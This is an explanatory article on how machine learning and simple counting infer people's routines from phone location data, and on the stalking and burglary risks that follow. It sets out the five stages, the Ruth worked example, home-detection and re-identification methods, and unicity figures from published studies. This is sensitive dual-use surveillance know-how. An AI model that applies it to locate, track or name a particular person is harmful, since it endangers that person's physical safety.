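# Machine learning inference of personal routines as a surveillance and physical security threat

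## What a personal routine reveals and how it is inferred

A personal routine is the set of places a person regularly visits and the times they visit them. Most routines cover only a few places. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, studied three months of mobile-phone records from a million people. In the average trace (a series of time-stamped locations from one device or person), ten places accounted for more than 85% of the activity. Routines are also stable. *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines* (2026) studied three separate groups of people and found that individuals kept dividing their time among a few kinds of day in much the same proportions, and that these proportions were distinctive enough to serve as a signature. The analysis left out location because too many GPS readings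 were missing, so its findings apply to the rhythm of people's days and not to where they spend them.

Machine learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, can reconstruct a person's routine from data that never states it. Organisations often publish their private facts outright, such as a headcount in a filing. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) points out that a person's private facts are mostly patterns across many small items. For example, a set of location traces can reveal where someone lives, and timestamps can reveal their schedule. Intelligence services call the resulting profile, which also includes the person's contacts and habits, a pattern of life.

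### Why it matters for physical safety

Anyone who knows a person's routine knows when their home is empty, where to find them and when they will be alone. City of Edinburgh Council's personal security guide, *Protect Yourself* (2015), describes people as relatively vulnerable when they answer the door, when they are about to drive off, and whenever an attacker can predict their movements. *Your 5-point personal security plan*, a leaflet from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends that people vary the times, places and routes of their day as much as possible.

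The best numbers concern burglary. Catalano (2010), in *Victimization During Household Burglary*, estimated from the US national crime survey that American households suffered 3.7 million burglaries a year between 2003 and 2007. No household member was home in 72.4% of them. About a quarter of the absent victims were at work, and nearly as many were out for leisure. Many homes are empty for much of a working day anyway, so these figures don't show that burglars choose empty homes. But Cromwell, Olson and Avary (1993), in *Modeling Decisions by Residential Burglars*, interviewed thirty active burglars, had them reconstruct their past crimes, and found that they judged risk partly by signs of whether anyone was home.

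The pandemic provided a rough test of routine activity theory, a standard idea in criminology, which holds that crime depends on the daily movements that bring offenders and targets together without a capable guardian nearby. The theory predicts that burglary should fall when everybody stays at home. Nivette, Zahnow and colleagues (2021), in *A global analysis of the impact of COVID-19 stay-at-home restrictions*, found an average fall of 28% across 20 cities, with larger falls where restrictions were stricter. Results ranged from an 84% drop in Lima to a 38% rise in San Francisco. In England and Wales, burglary stayed well below its pre-pandemic level afterwards. *Effects of Pandemic Response Measures on Crime Counts* suggests remote work and a rush to buy cameras and other security equipment as possible explanations.

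Occupancy matters to burglars, but inferred routines probably don't matter much to the ordinary burglar. Cromwell and colleagues' informants were opportunists who looked for signs of occupancy from the street and were easily diverted from one house to another. An inferred routine is valuable to someone targeting a particular person, such as a rich athlete, an exiled journalist or a former partner.

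### From a signal to a forecast

Inferring a routine takes five stages:

1. Somebody collects a signal.
2. Software turns the signal into presence at a place and time.
3. Repeated presences build up into a timetable.
4. Somebody links the timetable to a name.
5. The named timetable yields a forecast.

Ruth, a hypothetical dental hygienist, lives alone and has a weather app on her phone. Several times a day, the app sends out the phone's location and the time, under an identifier for the phone. After three weeks, most of the night-time points lie around one terraced house and most of the weekday points around one dental surgery. These are her anchors, the places that dominate a location trace at certain hours. A smaller cluster appears at a swimming pool on Tuesday evenings. The data doesn't include Ruth's name, but very few people could both live in that house and work at that surgery, and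 the surgery's website has staff photographs. Identifying her links the whole trace to her, including an afternoon at a hospital that she told nobody about. The Tuesday pattern suggests that her house will be empty next Tuesday from about half past six until a quarter past eight in the evening. This forecast may well be wrong. Ruth could stay home with a cold, or she could go swimming and leave her phone charging in the kitchen, in which case the data would wrongly suggest that she was home.

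Journalists at the German outlet netzpolitik.org and its partners have done this with real people, using free samples from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. *All you need to know about how adtech data exposes the EU* reports that the samples held 278 million location points from Belgium, each with a device identifier, covering a few weeks in 2024 and 2025. The team used them to work out the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. The team's full collection has 13 billion points from many countries.

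Some stages of inferring a routine don't need machine learning. Researchers use the term "point of interest" for a place that someone visits often and stays at for a significant time. *INTACT* (2025), a paper on keeping such data on the phone itself, notes that these points can reveal a home, a workplace or leisure habits. Finding where a phone spends its nights takes little more than counting. Sometimes the information is already public. Thieves who burgled American football players appeared to rely on published team schedules, according to a league memo quoted by KVIA, a Texas television station. Machine learning is more useful when the signal is noisy, when there are millions of traces to sort, or when someone wants to predict a person's movements on a specific day rather than learn their usual pattern.

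### Where the data come from

Direct location data contain a position, or something close to one. Phones, the main source, combine GPS, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile signals to fix their position, sometimes to within metres (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). Apps pass that position on in two main ways. Some contain a software development kit, ready-made code from another company, which can collect locations for sale. Others leak locations through advertising auctions.

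In these auctions, known as real-time bidding, when someone opens an app with space for an advert, an exchange sends a description of the device and its user to potentially dozens of bidders, often with a location attached. The bidders have milliseconds to make an offer. Only the winner shows its advert, but every bidder receives the data, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns that little or nothing technical stops the losers from keeping it. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that one broker, Mobilewalla, kept data from auctions it lost, and that it gathered more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. Mobilewalla had no direct dealings with the people concerned. It also bought locations and phone numbers from other brokers, according to the Federal Register's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order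 To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

The location data that buyers receive varies in quality. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) reports in *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) that a Belgian journalist received a free sample of about 100 million locations from a million devices, covering two weeks of 2025. That averages only about seven points per device per day, but he could still identify people in it. Joseph Cox, a reporter who has covered this trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and may need cleaning before it is useful. Brokers also combine locations with other records. *Your Phone Knows You’re at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, 2026) describes a leukaemia patient whose phone showed him adverts for fake cures during visits to his oncologist.

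Mobile networks hold a coarser record, because a phone has to connect to a mast. Farzanehfar and colleagues used records that gave an antenna and an hour, which places a person within roughly a square kilometre. Networks have also sold access to location data. Bode, Cushing and Masnick report in *location data* that the US Supreme Court sided 8–1 with the telecoms regulator in 2026 over its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for doing so. Fitness apps record the whole route of a run, which for many people starts and ends at the front door. A camera records a face or a number plate at a known place, and a post or photograph may carry a place tag or show a recognisable background.

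Indirect signals contain no position, so an observer has to infer presence from by-products of ordinary life, such as the data traffic of household devices. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors*, a 2025 experiment on encrypted home Wi-Fi, logged when a resident's phone sent data over three weeks, without reading the content. A weekly schedule was visible by eye. The gaps fitted attendance at a university, but the data could not confirm that the person had gone there. Absence is typically easier to infer than destination. Future mobile networks may provide more of these signals, since engineers intend 6G equipment to sense its surroundings with the same radio waves that carry calls. *ISAC Privacy* (2026) lists walking and sleeping habits among the things an eavesdropper could infer from such signals.

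Language models can analyze all this data together. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a system, PRIVA-SEE, that fed data from volunteers' phones to a language model. The volunteers then judged the model's inferences, which were often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's inferences about similar users, though some were wrong. About 8.5% concerned medical conditions, sometimes including doctors' names, and some revealed information about the user's friends and family.

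### Who does the inferring

States have the most money and the widest access. They can buy data, compel companies to hand it over, or break into systems abroad, as reportedly happened with street cameras in Tehran. CPJ cites an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, into Webloc, a commercial product that tracks hundreds of millions of people through app and advertising data. Webloc's customers have included Hungarian intelligence, police in El Salvador, and American military and law-enforcement agencies. Penlink, which sells Webloc, disputes the findings.

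Police forces usually have smaller budgets, but within their own country they can use the courts. A geofence warrant requires a company to produce records of the devices it tracked in a given area during a given period. Macdonald reports that Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Google has since moved much of its location history onto users' phones. Police can also buy data.

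Criminals can't compel anyone to hand over data and may not want to leave a record of buying it. They can still use free data samples, watch the victim, and read what the victim posts. Associated Press' *FBI issues warning to leagues about organized crime groups targeting pro athletes* (2024) reports that, after a run of burglaries at athletes' homes, the FBI warned that organised theft groups were using public information and social media to follow players' comings and goings. In the warning, which doesn't mention machine learning, the FBI described what the thieves were after as the victim's "pattern of life", according to the text quoted by Good Morning America.

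People who know the victim have the least money and often the best access. A former partner already has the victim's name, address, workplace and car, and perhaps still the password to a shared account. Such a person can skip the expensive stages and needs to learn only whether tonight is different from other nights. People who know the victim also account for a large part of the danger. In the burglaries Catalano counted where someone was at home and suffered violence, the victim knew the offender in 65% of cases, and the offender was a stranger in 28%. In England and Wales, an estimated 5.2 million people aged 16 and over experienced sexual assault, domestic abuse or stalking in the year to March 2025, according to the BBC's *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says*. That estimate does not show how many of the perpetrators used location data.

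### Ordinary uses of the same inference

Most of these methods have legitimate uses. Farzanehfar and colleagues list urban planning and the tracking of Ebola and COVID-19 among the uses of mobility data. A thermostat can save energy by learning when a house is empty, which is also what a burglar would want to know. In elderly care, a sensor can raise an alarm when someone fails to get up at the usual hour. *Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines* proposes similar health monitoring that would compare people with their own past rather than with an average.

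These uses require different amounts of personal detail. A traffic planner can work from an anonymous count of the people crossing a bridge at eight in the morning. A carer needs to know about a particular person at home, so removing that person's identity from the data would defeat the purpose.

### Reading an accuracy figure

Tests of these attacks usually report precision, the share of an attack's answers that are right, and recall, the share of findable targets that it finds. Both depend on auxiliary information, which is whatever the attacker already knows from elsewhere and uses to make a match. This might be a post tagged with a place, or a time the attacker saw the person make a call at a bus stop.

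Suppose an attacker has 100 names and, as auxiliary information, knows roughly where each person lives and works. The attacker also has a large file of unnamed traces, and 80 of the 100 people have a trace in it. The software proposes a match for 50 of the names, and 40 of those matches are correct. Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is 40 out of 80, or 50%. If the attacker sets the software to propose only high-confidence matches, it might propose 20, of which 19 are correct. Precision rises to 95% and recall drops to about 24%.

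Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the attacker. A thief who will accept any rich victim on the list can tolerate low recall, because a few reliable matches are enough. Recall matters a great deal to someone hunting a particular person, because it is roughly the chance that a findable target gets found. Low precision harms the people who are misidentified, such as the ten in the first run above who had their names attached to a stranger's movements. More auxiliary information generally improves both precision and recall. Researchers measure how little of it an attacker needs using unicity, the share of people in a dataset whom a given number of known points singles out.

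## Turning location points into a timetable and a forecast

Software turns a location trace into a routine by grouping its points into stays, grouping the stays into places, and labelling each place by the hours the person spends there. Most of this requires only simple counting, and even forecasts based on counting are nearly as accurate as those from machine learning.

### From points to stays

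A stay is a series of location points close enough together, for long enough, to suggest that the person has stopped. Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016), in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, studied 454 students in Copenhagen whose phones recorded a location every 15 minutes. They counted a stay when the phone moved less than 50 metres between readings, and ignored stays of 15 minutes or less, which removed most pauses during commutes. The average student made about three stays a day. A clustering algorithm then merged neighbouring stays into places roughly the size of a large building. They drew one student's record as a calendar with a colour for each place. It showed the student going to class in the morning, returning home in the evening and, in week 20, moving to a new home.

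Commercial data are usually much patchier, because many apps report a location only while someone is using them. *Few Shot Semi-Supervised Learning for Abnormal Stop Detection from Sparse GPS Trajectories* (2025) notes that a stop can be missed if the gap between two points is longer than the stop itself. *The Effect of Limited Mobility on the Experienced Segregation of Foreign-born Minorities* (2024), which relied on app data, describes the opposite error, in which two points at the same spot are merged into one long stay even though the person went out and came back in between. Analysts therefore set a maximum gap between points in the same stay, but a maximum short enough to detect a trip to the shops can also split a night's sleep into several stays. The 2024 study tried every value from one to twelve hours.

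The number of points in a trace is a poor guide to its quality. *Garden city* (2024) simulated two traces of the same movements with the same average number of points, but bunched the points differently in time. A fine-grained stop detector missed a stop in one trace and split a stop in two in the other.

### Finding home and work

The usual assumption is that a person's home is where their phone is at night. *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* (Recalde, Sameen and colleagues, 2026) turns that assumption into a simple procedure and tests it against real addresses. GHOST keeps only the night-time points, lays a grid over them, and picks the square with the longest "stay-time". It then estimates the home's location as the average position of the densest patch of points in that square. Stay-time is the span between the first and last night-time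 readings in a square, not the number of hours spent there. A friend's spare room where the person slept only on the first and last nights of the data could therefore score about as high as their own home.

Ten volunteers recorded their movements for about 12 days, with data covering a little under half of each day on average. GHOST still placed their homes an average of 22 metres from the true address (about four terraced houses). The average error was 787 metres on a larger, noisier set of traces from Boston.

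The average errors reported for the competing methods are misleadingly high. One popular package picks the most common night-time coordinate, and its average error for the ten volunteers was 24 kilometres. Recalde and colleagues also report a second error measure, which gives large misses more weight. The two figures are consistent only if the package misplaced one volunteer by about 240 kilometres and the other nine by an average of 23 metres or less. This simple rule therefore did about as well as GHOST for nine of the ten volunteers. The tenth may have spent several nights away.

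Turning a phone off at night doesn't hide a home either. Recalde and colleagues deleted every night-time point and had GHOST use weekend daytimes instead. Two of the ten volunteers then had too little data, but for the other eight, GHOST located the home with an average error of 14 metres.

Locations recorded during weekday working hours indicate a workplace in the same way, if the person has one. The Copenhagen students, for example, moved between several classrooms a week. A night-shift worker can have home and workplace labelled the wrong way round, and someone with two homes may have only one of them identified.

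A timetable can be used to restore dates that a publisher has removed. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, examined 75 days of traces from 100,000 people in Japan, released with day numbers in place of dates. A repeating pattern of five days with sharp commuting peaks and two without showed which days were weekdays. Five weekdays, one of them a Tuesday, lacked the peaks and looked like extra days off. They matched only one run of Japanese public holidays between 2015 and 2024, so the data must have started on 15 September 2019. With that start date, the quietest day in the residential areas was the day of Typhoon Hagibis. The team also used pairs of homes and workplaces to single people out.

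### What survives when most points are missing

Suppose that the weather app of Ruth, the hypothetical dental hygienist, sends twelve points one Tuesday:

- home at 00:40 and 06:55
- the surgery at 08:35 and 12:20
- a bakery at 12:50
- the surgery at 13:30 and 16:40
- home at 17:50
- the swimming pool at 18:40 and 19:55
- home at 20:30 and 23:15

If a stay needs two consecutive points at one place, at least 15 minutes apart, Ruth has five stays: a night at home, two halves of a working day, a swim and a late evening at home. The bakery doesn't count as a stay, and neither does her stop at home before the swim, although that single point at home still helps with the timing. She left the house between 17:50 and 18:40 and got back between 19:55 and 20:30. If she keeps the same hours, points recorded at different minutes on two more Tuesdays could narrow these times to about 18:30 and 20:15.

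Suppose the app continues like this for three weeks, producing about 250 points, and someone then deletes three quarters of them at random.

| Conclusion | Points behind it | Expected number left | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Ruth lives | 42 at night | 10 or 11 | Survives |
| Where she works | About 60 on weekdays | About 15 | Survives |
| She swims on Tuesdays | 6, over three evenings | 1 or 2 | 41% chance that two or more Tuesdays still have a point at the pool |
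| She spent an afternoon at a hospital | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 16% chance that the two points needed for a stay remain |

Home and work can still be identified because Ruth goes back to them nearly every day. A weekly habit is much harder to recover, and her departure time on any particular evening is usually lost. The hospital visit is less well hidden than the table suggests. There is a 58% chance that at least one of its three points remains, and one point inside a hospital may be more than Ruth would want anyone to have.

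Random deletion is also a fairly easy test, because real gaps come in clumps. If Ruth opened the app only on the bus, the app might send hundreds of points but none from either anchor.

### The limits of prediction

The more regular a person's movements are, the more accurately they can be forecast. The standard measure of this regularity is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among 2^S equally likely places has S bits. Someone who wandered at random among 64 places would therefore have an entropy of six bits. Entropy is lower when a person visits some places more often than others, or visits them in a regular order.

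Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, turns an entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. The ceiling is the value of P that solves

S = H(P) + (1 − P) log2(N − 1)

where S is the entropy of the movements, N is the number of places, and H(P) = −P log2 P − (1 − P) log2(1 − P). The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that a forecaster with accuracy P can leave. H(P) is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is correct. When the forecast is wrong, which happens a fraction 1 − P of the time, the person is at one of N − 1 other places, and the uncertainty is greatest if all of those are equally likely. A more accurate forecaster leaves less uncertainty, so no forecaster can do better than the P at which the two sides balance.

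For N = 50 and S = 0.8 bits, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.39 = 0.76 at P = 0.93, which is slightly too low. At P = 0.92 it is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, which is slightly too high. P is therefore about 0.926, which rounds to 0.93. Doubling the entropy to 1.6 bits lowers the ceiling to about 0.83.

People are easier to predict at some moments than at others, but the formula still gives a valid ceiling on accuracy when it uses their average entropy. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that the curve linking entropy to accuracy is concave, so the true accuracy, averaged over easy and hard moments, can't exceed that ceiling.

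In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Song, Qu and colleagues applied this method to three months of mobile-phone billing records. They picked 50,000 fairly active people out of about 10 million and dropped the 5,000 with the largest gaps in their records. Each call placed a person near a mast covering about three square kilometres. For a typical person, about 70% of hours had no location, so the researchers extrapolated the entropy from the hours that did. They had first checked this approach on 100 people with hourly records.

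The typical entropy was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between fewer than two equally likely places. The upper limit on prediction accuracy was about 93% for most people and at least 80% for everyone. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as people who stayed within about ten.

That 93% is the most a perfect forecaster could achieve, and Song and colleagues didn't build one. They did test something close to an ordinary timetable by measuring how often a person was at their most usual place for that hour of the week. People were there about 70% of the time overall and about 90% at night, with dips around lunchtime and between six and seven in the evening. These figures overstate how well the timetable would predict new data, because they were measured on the same data that defined the usual places.

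### Staying put

Much of this predictability comes from people not moving. A person sitting at a desk at ten o'clock will probably still be there at eleven. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) measured this effect in 604 participants from the same Copenhagen project. With hourly steps and areas about as coarse as those in the 2010 study, the ceiling on prediction accuracy was 95.5%, and a rule that always predicted "no change" was right 88.3% of the time.

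They then excluded the periods when people stayed put and asked only where each person would go next. The ceiling on accuracy fell to 71%, and a simple forecaster was right 40% of the time. Cuttone and colleagues, using data from the same project, found a ceiling of 68% and an accuracy of about 40%. Students may be harder to predict than people with one workplace, so these figures could be low for someone like Ruth.

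The size of the target area matters just as much. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, by Lu, Wetter and colleagues, reports accuracies of 87% to 95% using phone records from 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. According to Cuttone and colleagues, the task was to predict the prefecture, an area the size of a county, where a person would end the day. A prediction that coarse would not tell an attacker which building the person would be in.

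The entropy method needs the true probabilities behind a person's movements, but researchers only have estimates, as *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) points out. *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the entropy ceiling with real forecasts of check-ins, the visits that people record on a social app, in New York and Tokyo, and repeated the test with varying amounts of scrambled data. On average, the ceiling was 44 percentage points above the best of three forecasters. Estimates based on how often near-identical histories lead to different next places came much closer, and the best-matching version of this general approach was within about one point.

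That suggests the forecasters were already using most of the information in their inputs. Better inputs raise the limit, so the limit doesn't mean that people are inherently that unpredictable. Adding the time or the type of place improved accuracy by three to five points.

For physical security, the easier prediction is often the more important one. A burglar can use an hour-by-hour timetable to estimate whether Ruth will be home at seven on a Tuesday, and doesn't need to know where she will go after the pool. Someone who wants to be waiting at her next stop does need to predict that, and the accuracy figures for next-place prediction are much lower. The timetable is also least reliable around the times when people come and go.

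### Counting versus learning

The simplest serious forecaster is a Markov chain. It counts how often a person has gone from each place to each of the others, and predicts the most common next stop. If Ruth has gone straight home from the surgery on 12 of 15 working days, it predicts that she will go home. The basic version uses only her current location, so its prediction from the surgery is the same on a Tuesday evening as on a Wednesday evening.

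Other forecasting models use more of the history. A recurrent network processes the visits in order and updates a summary after each one. A transformer compares all the visits with one another and learns which ones matter, so a visit last Tuesday can affect the forecast more than one this morning. A language model can take the history as text and use information about places from its training data, for instance that people often go to a pharmacy after a doctor's appointment.

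In some tests, a Markov chain predicts a person's next location almost as well as the best neural network. Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets*, gave each method five guesses at the next place. On check-ins from New York, the Markov chain's guesses included the right place 24.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the best neural network and 21.3% for a plain recurrent one. In Tokyo, the gap between the chain and the best network was only one point. These results are some evidence against the claim in *A Foundational Individual Mobility Prediction Model based on Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) that Markov methods, though easy to interpret, are poor at learning complex patterns.

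Neural networks helped much more with taxis in Porto, where the best network scored 45.3% and the Markov chain 30.9%. Taxi traces are dense, with a reading every few seconds, while check-ins are sparse. This suggests that neural networks need plenty of data to outperform the chain, though a taxi's day is also very different from a person's.

Newer models have improved on those networks. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Mobility Analytics with Semantic Location Tokenization* (2025) found that transformers did best among the conventional neural networks it compared. Language models with no training on the task did slightly worse than several of the conventional networks, but the paper's own language model, which was trained on the task, beat every other model on most measures.

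But how well a trained model compares with a simple baseline depends heavily on the baseline chosen. In *Beyond Long-Tail POIs* (2026), most of the correct answers were places the person had visited before, yet always guessing the person's most visited place did far worse than the trained model. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) used a better rule, which combined how often and how recently someone had visited each place. Across 1,000 test cases, the rule's first guess was right 33.0% of the time, compared with 34.8% for a model trained for the task and 18.5% for a language model.

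Even those figures need some care, because in 62% of cases the right answer was the farthest place on the list of candidates, and the trained model did much better in those cases than in the others. In the remaining 38%, the language model scored 27.6% and beat the trained model, but the counting rule beat both. When a person's history is already available, elaborate software currently seems to give an attacker very little advantage over a well-chosen counting rule.

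Predicting when someone will visit a place is a separate task from predicting where they will go next. *TraXion* (2026) presents a model that gets general training on movement data before training for specific tasks. Its top ten predictions included the correct next place more often than those of earlier methods in Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin. Two competing models were better at predicting the time of the visit to within an hour, but far worse at predicting the place. The timing would matter more to someone hoping to find a house empty.

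### New cities and new places

Models like this, trained on many people's movements and then adapted to new tasks or areas, are called trajectory foundation models. They are useful mainly because they can work where local data are scarce. *MoveFM-R* (2025) describes one that combines a movement model with a language model. The researchers tested it on each of four cities after training it on the other three. In Chicago, Seattle and Washington, it did better without local training than DeepMove, an older recurrent network, did after training on the full local data.

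Knowledge of language appears to help a model predict movement in a new city. When *MoveFM-R* compared two earlier models in unfamiliar cities, the one built on a language model beat the one that had learned only from sequences of places. Seattle and Chicago have different street layouts, but a gym serves the same purpose in both. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) cites such general knowledge of places and activities as one reason to use language models when conventional models struggle to generalise.

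A foundation model's ability to work without local training data matters less for surveillance of one person, because a count of that person's past visits doesn't need such data either and works in any city where they have a history. A foundation model is more useful when that history is short, for example when the target has just moved or the trace covers only a few days.

No method is good at predicting visits to places that are new to the person, and such visits are common. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20% to 25% of the students' moves were to places they hadn't been before, and that students visited about 70% of their places only once. A forecaster that chooses among known places gets all of those moves to new places wrong. The researchers also tried to predict only whether the next stop would be somewhere new. Their best model identified 65% of the new places, but only 30% of its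 predictions of a new place were correct.

Neural networks still predict unfamiliar journeys poorly. In Luca and colleagues' New York data, when a test trajectory had under 20% overlap with the training data, the right place was among the five predictions only 3% to 8% of the time, depending on the method. Above 80% overlap, the range was 74% to 89%. The networks had mostly memorised journeys. Reranking their predictions using general facts about human movement, such as people's preference for short trips, raised the best network's score on the unfamiliar trajectories from 7.6% to 10.1%.

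Results were similar in the 2026 benchmark with the counting rule. Its trained model seemed to predict 13.9% of first-time visits correctly. In the 142 cases where the new place wasn't the farthest one on the list, its accuracy fell to 2.3%, compared with 0.7% for the language model, zero for the counting rule and 1% for random guessing.

Cuttone and colleagues suspected that location history alone might never be enough for good forecasts, which would also need data from email, social media, calendars or class schedules. If Ruth books a table for Saturday at a restaurant she has never visited, her location history can't predict the visit, but the confirmation email contains the address and time.

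## Matching an unnamed location trace to a person

A timetable threatens a particular person only once somebody attaches a name to it. Organisations that hold location data usually try to prevent this through pseudonymisation, which replaces each name or phone number with a random code but leaves the movements unchanged. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019), a survey of attacks on location traces, calls this "a very mild level of protection". After London's transport authority tracked passengers' phones by Wi-Fi in a pilot project on the Underground, it refused a freedom-of-information request for the pseudonymised records because someone might be able to identify the passengers.

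Replacing names with random codes doesn't help much because the movements themselves are distinctive. An attacker with a large file of traces can look for the one that fits what they know about a particular person, or pick any trace, work out where that person sleeps, and look up who lives there.

### How few points it takes

Each point in a location trace is a place and a time, recorded at the dataset's level of detail. To measure unicity, researchers pick a trace at random, draw a few of its points at random, and count how many traces in the dataset contain all of those points. If only one does, the person is unique. Unicity is the share of people who are unique.

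Suppose Ruth, the dental hygienist, is one of 100,000 people in a file. Perhaps 300 of them were near her surgery between noon and one o'clock on a particular Tuesday. Four of those 300 were also near the swimming pool at seven that evening, and only one of the four was in Ruth's street at midnight. Together these facts single out her trace, though none of them is secret or unusual.

The best-known measurement is in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues. In fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, four points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of them. *There goes Wally* (2018), by Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues, found the same 95% in a single day of records from more than 30 million customers of one mobile operator. These records were much denser than billing data because the network logged a phone about 279 times a day on average.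 One known point typically narrowed the 30 million people to about 300, and a second narrowed them to about three.

| Dataset | Detail of each point | Two points | Three points | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrgelis and colleagues: over 30 million people, one day | 5 minutes, 200 metres | 35% | 80% | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues: 1 million people, three months | 1 hour, about 1 square kilometre | 69% | 93% | 98% |
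| Mishra and colleagues: 100,000 people, 75 days | 30 minutes, about 500 metres | 97% | About 100% | About 100% |

Some people are easier to single out than others. In the one-day data, people whom three points always singled out had been to about 17 places that day on average, compared with between five and six for people whom three points almost never singled out. Points from rarely visited places were more identifying than points from busy ones, and points from working hours were more identifying than points from the night.

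How often people make calls also affects how easily a trace can be matched to them, because someone who rarely calls leaves few points to match. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* examined call records from Shenzhen, where four points singled out nearly 75% of people and further points raised the share only to about 80%. Only 37% of Shenzhen's mobile users were frequent callers, versus 80% in the American data the paper used for comparison.

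### Coarser data and larger populations

De Montjoye and colleagues found that blurring location data, by using larger areas and longer time slots, lowers unicity very slowly. In their data, unicity fell with roughly the 1/10 power of resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would therefore cut unicity by only about a fifth (10^(−1/10) ≈ 0.79), and halving it would take data about a thousand times coarser (2^10 = 1,024).

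The 1/10 power rule doesn't hold everywhere. When Pyrgelis and colleagues lengthened their time slots from five minutes to an hour, the share singled out by four points fell from 95% to 35%, well below the roughly 74% the rule predicts. Enlarging the location squares from 200 metres to a kilometre across lowered the share only to 92%, though 25-kilometre squares cut it to roughly a quarter of its original level.

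Longer time slots probably helped so much partly because the data covered a single day. Many people spend most of a day in one or two places, so several points from the same day may add little to one another. Farzanehfar and colleagues also used records with hourly time slots, but their points were spread over three months, and four points still singled out 98% of people. Their dataset was also about thirty times smaller, which accounts for some of the difference. An attacker with more points could overcome the blurring anyway, since ten points singled out 81% of people in the one-day data even with hourly slots.

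Critics have also argued that high unicity is an artefact of small datasets, since more people means more potential doubles. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that with four known points, unicity would fall to about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar and colleagues, who include de Montjoye, tested El Emam's method on their own data. Given a unicity of 86% for 200,000 people and two points, the method predicted 30% for a million people, but the measured figure was about 70%. The method underestimates unicity because it assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one perfect double, which produces the lowest mathematically possible estimate.

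To estimate unicity for a whole country, the researchers built a statistical model of how often people use their phones, at what hours, and how they divide their time among places. With four points per person, the model put unicity at 93% for 60 million people. When the researchers varied the model's inputs widely, the estimate for 20 million people ranged from 43% to 100%.

They also calculated a lower bound that doesn't depend on the model. If people's traces are independent of one another, unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending the slope measured at a million people in a straight line must give an underestimate. For 60 million people, the lower bound is 22% with four points and 87% with five. The four-point bound is too low to settle much by itself, but the five-point bound is strong evidence that a large population doesn't prevent people from being identified.

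### Home and work

A unicity test uses random points from a trace, but a real attacker is likely to know some places better than others, most obviously the person's home and workplace. A trace reveals both even when most of its points are missing.

In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (2009), Golle and Partridge calculated how many American workers share the same pair of home and work locations. If an attacker knows only the county of each location, the median worker is one of 34,980 people with the same pair. If the attacker knows the census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, the figure is 21. If the attacker knows the census block, often a single city block, the figure is one, which means at least half of workers have a pair that nobody else shares. People who live and work in different regions are even easier to pick out.

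These figures are more worrying than unicity within a sample because they cover the whole working population. If a person's pair is unique among all workers, no worker outside the dataset shares it either.

Phone mast records show the same two places less precisely. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, Zang and Bolot showed in 2011 that an attacker who had some users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from the two masts they used most. In the more revealing Japanese traces, Mishra and colleagues found that about 68% of people had a pair of home and work squares that nobody else in the data shared. Adding the next most visited place raised this to 91%, and adding one more raised it to 98%. If Ruth's home and surgery didn't single her out, adding the swimming pool very likely would.

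### Putting a name to the trace

Unicity tests check only whether known points match a single trace. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) went further and tried to recover names. He had at least two weeks of GPS data from the cars of 172 volunteers whose real names and addresses he knew. The software estimated where each driver lived, then looked up the coordinates in a free online phone directory and took the nearest listing.

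Taking the middle of a person's last stops before 3 a.m. each day located their home with a typical error of 61 metres. A method that learned the hours when people tend to be home had a typical error of about 2.4 kilometres. But the best methods for recovering names got only nine of the 172 right, or about 5%.

The directory was the main obstacle. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses, he found the right name for only 33% of them. Of the addresses, 43% weren't listed, 13% were in buildings with several homes, and 11% were listed under someone else's name. Even if he had located every driver's home correctly, he would have named about 57 of them.

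An error of 61 metres also covers several houses on an ordinary street. The software that converted coordinates into addresses estimated house numbers as if they were evenly spaced between junctions, and the best method found the correct address for 22 drivers, or 13%. A third of 13% is about 4%, close to the 5% that Krumm achieved, so these two problems seem to account for most of the failures. Some drivers also parked away from home, and a tracker carried by the person would have handled those cases better.

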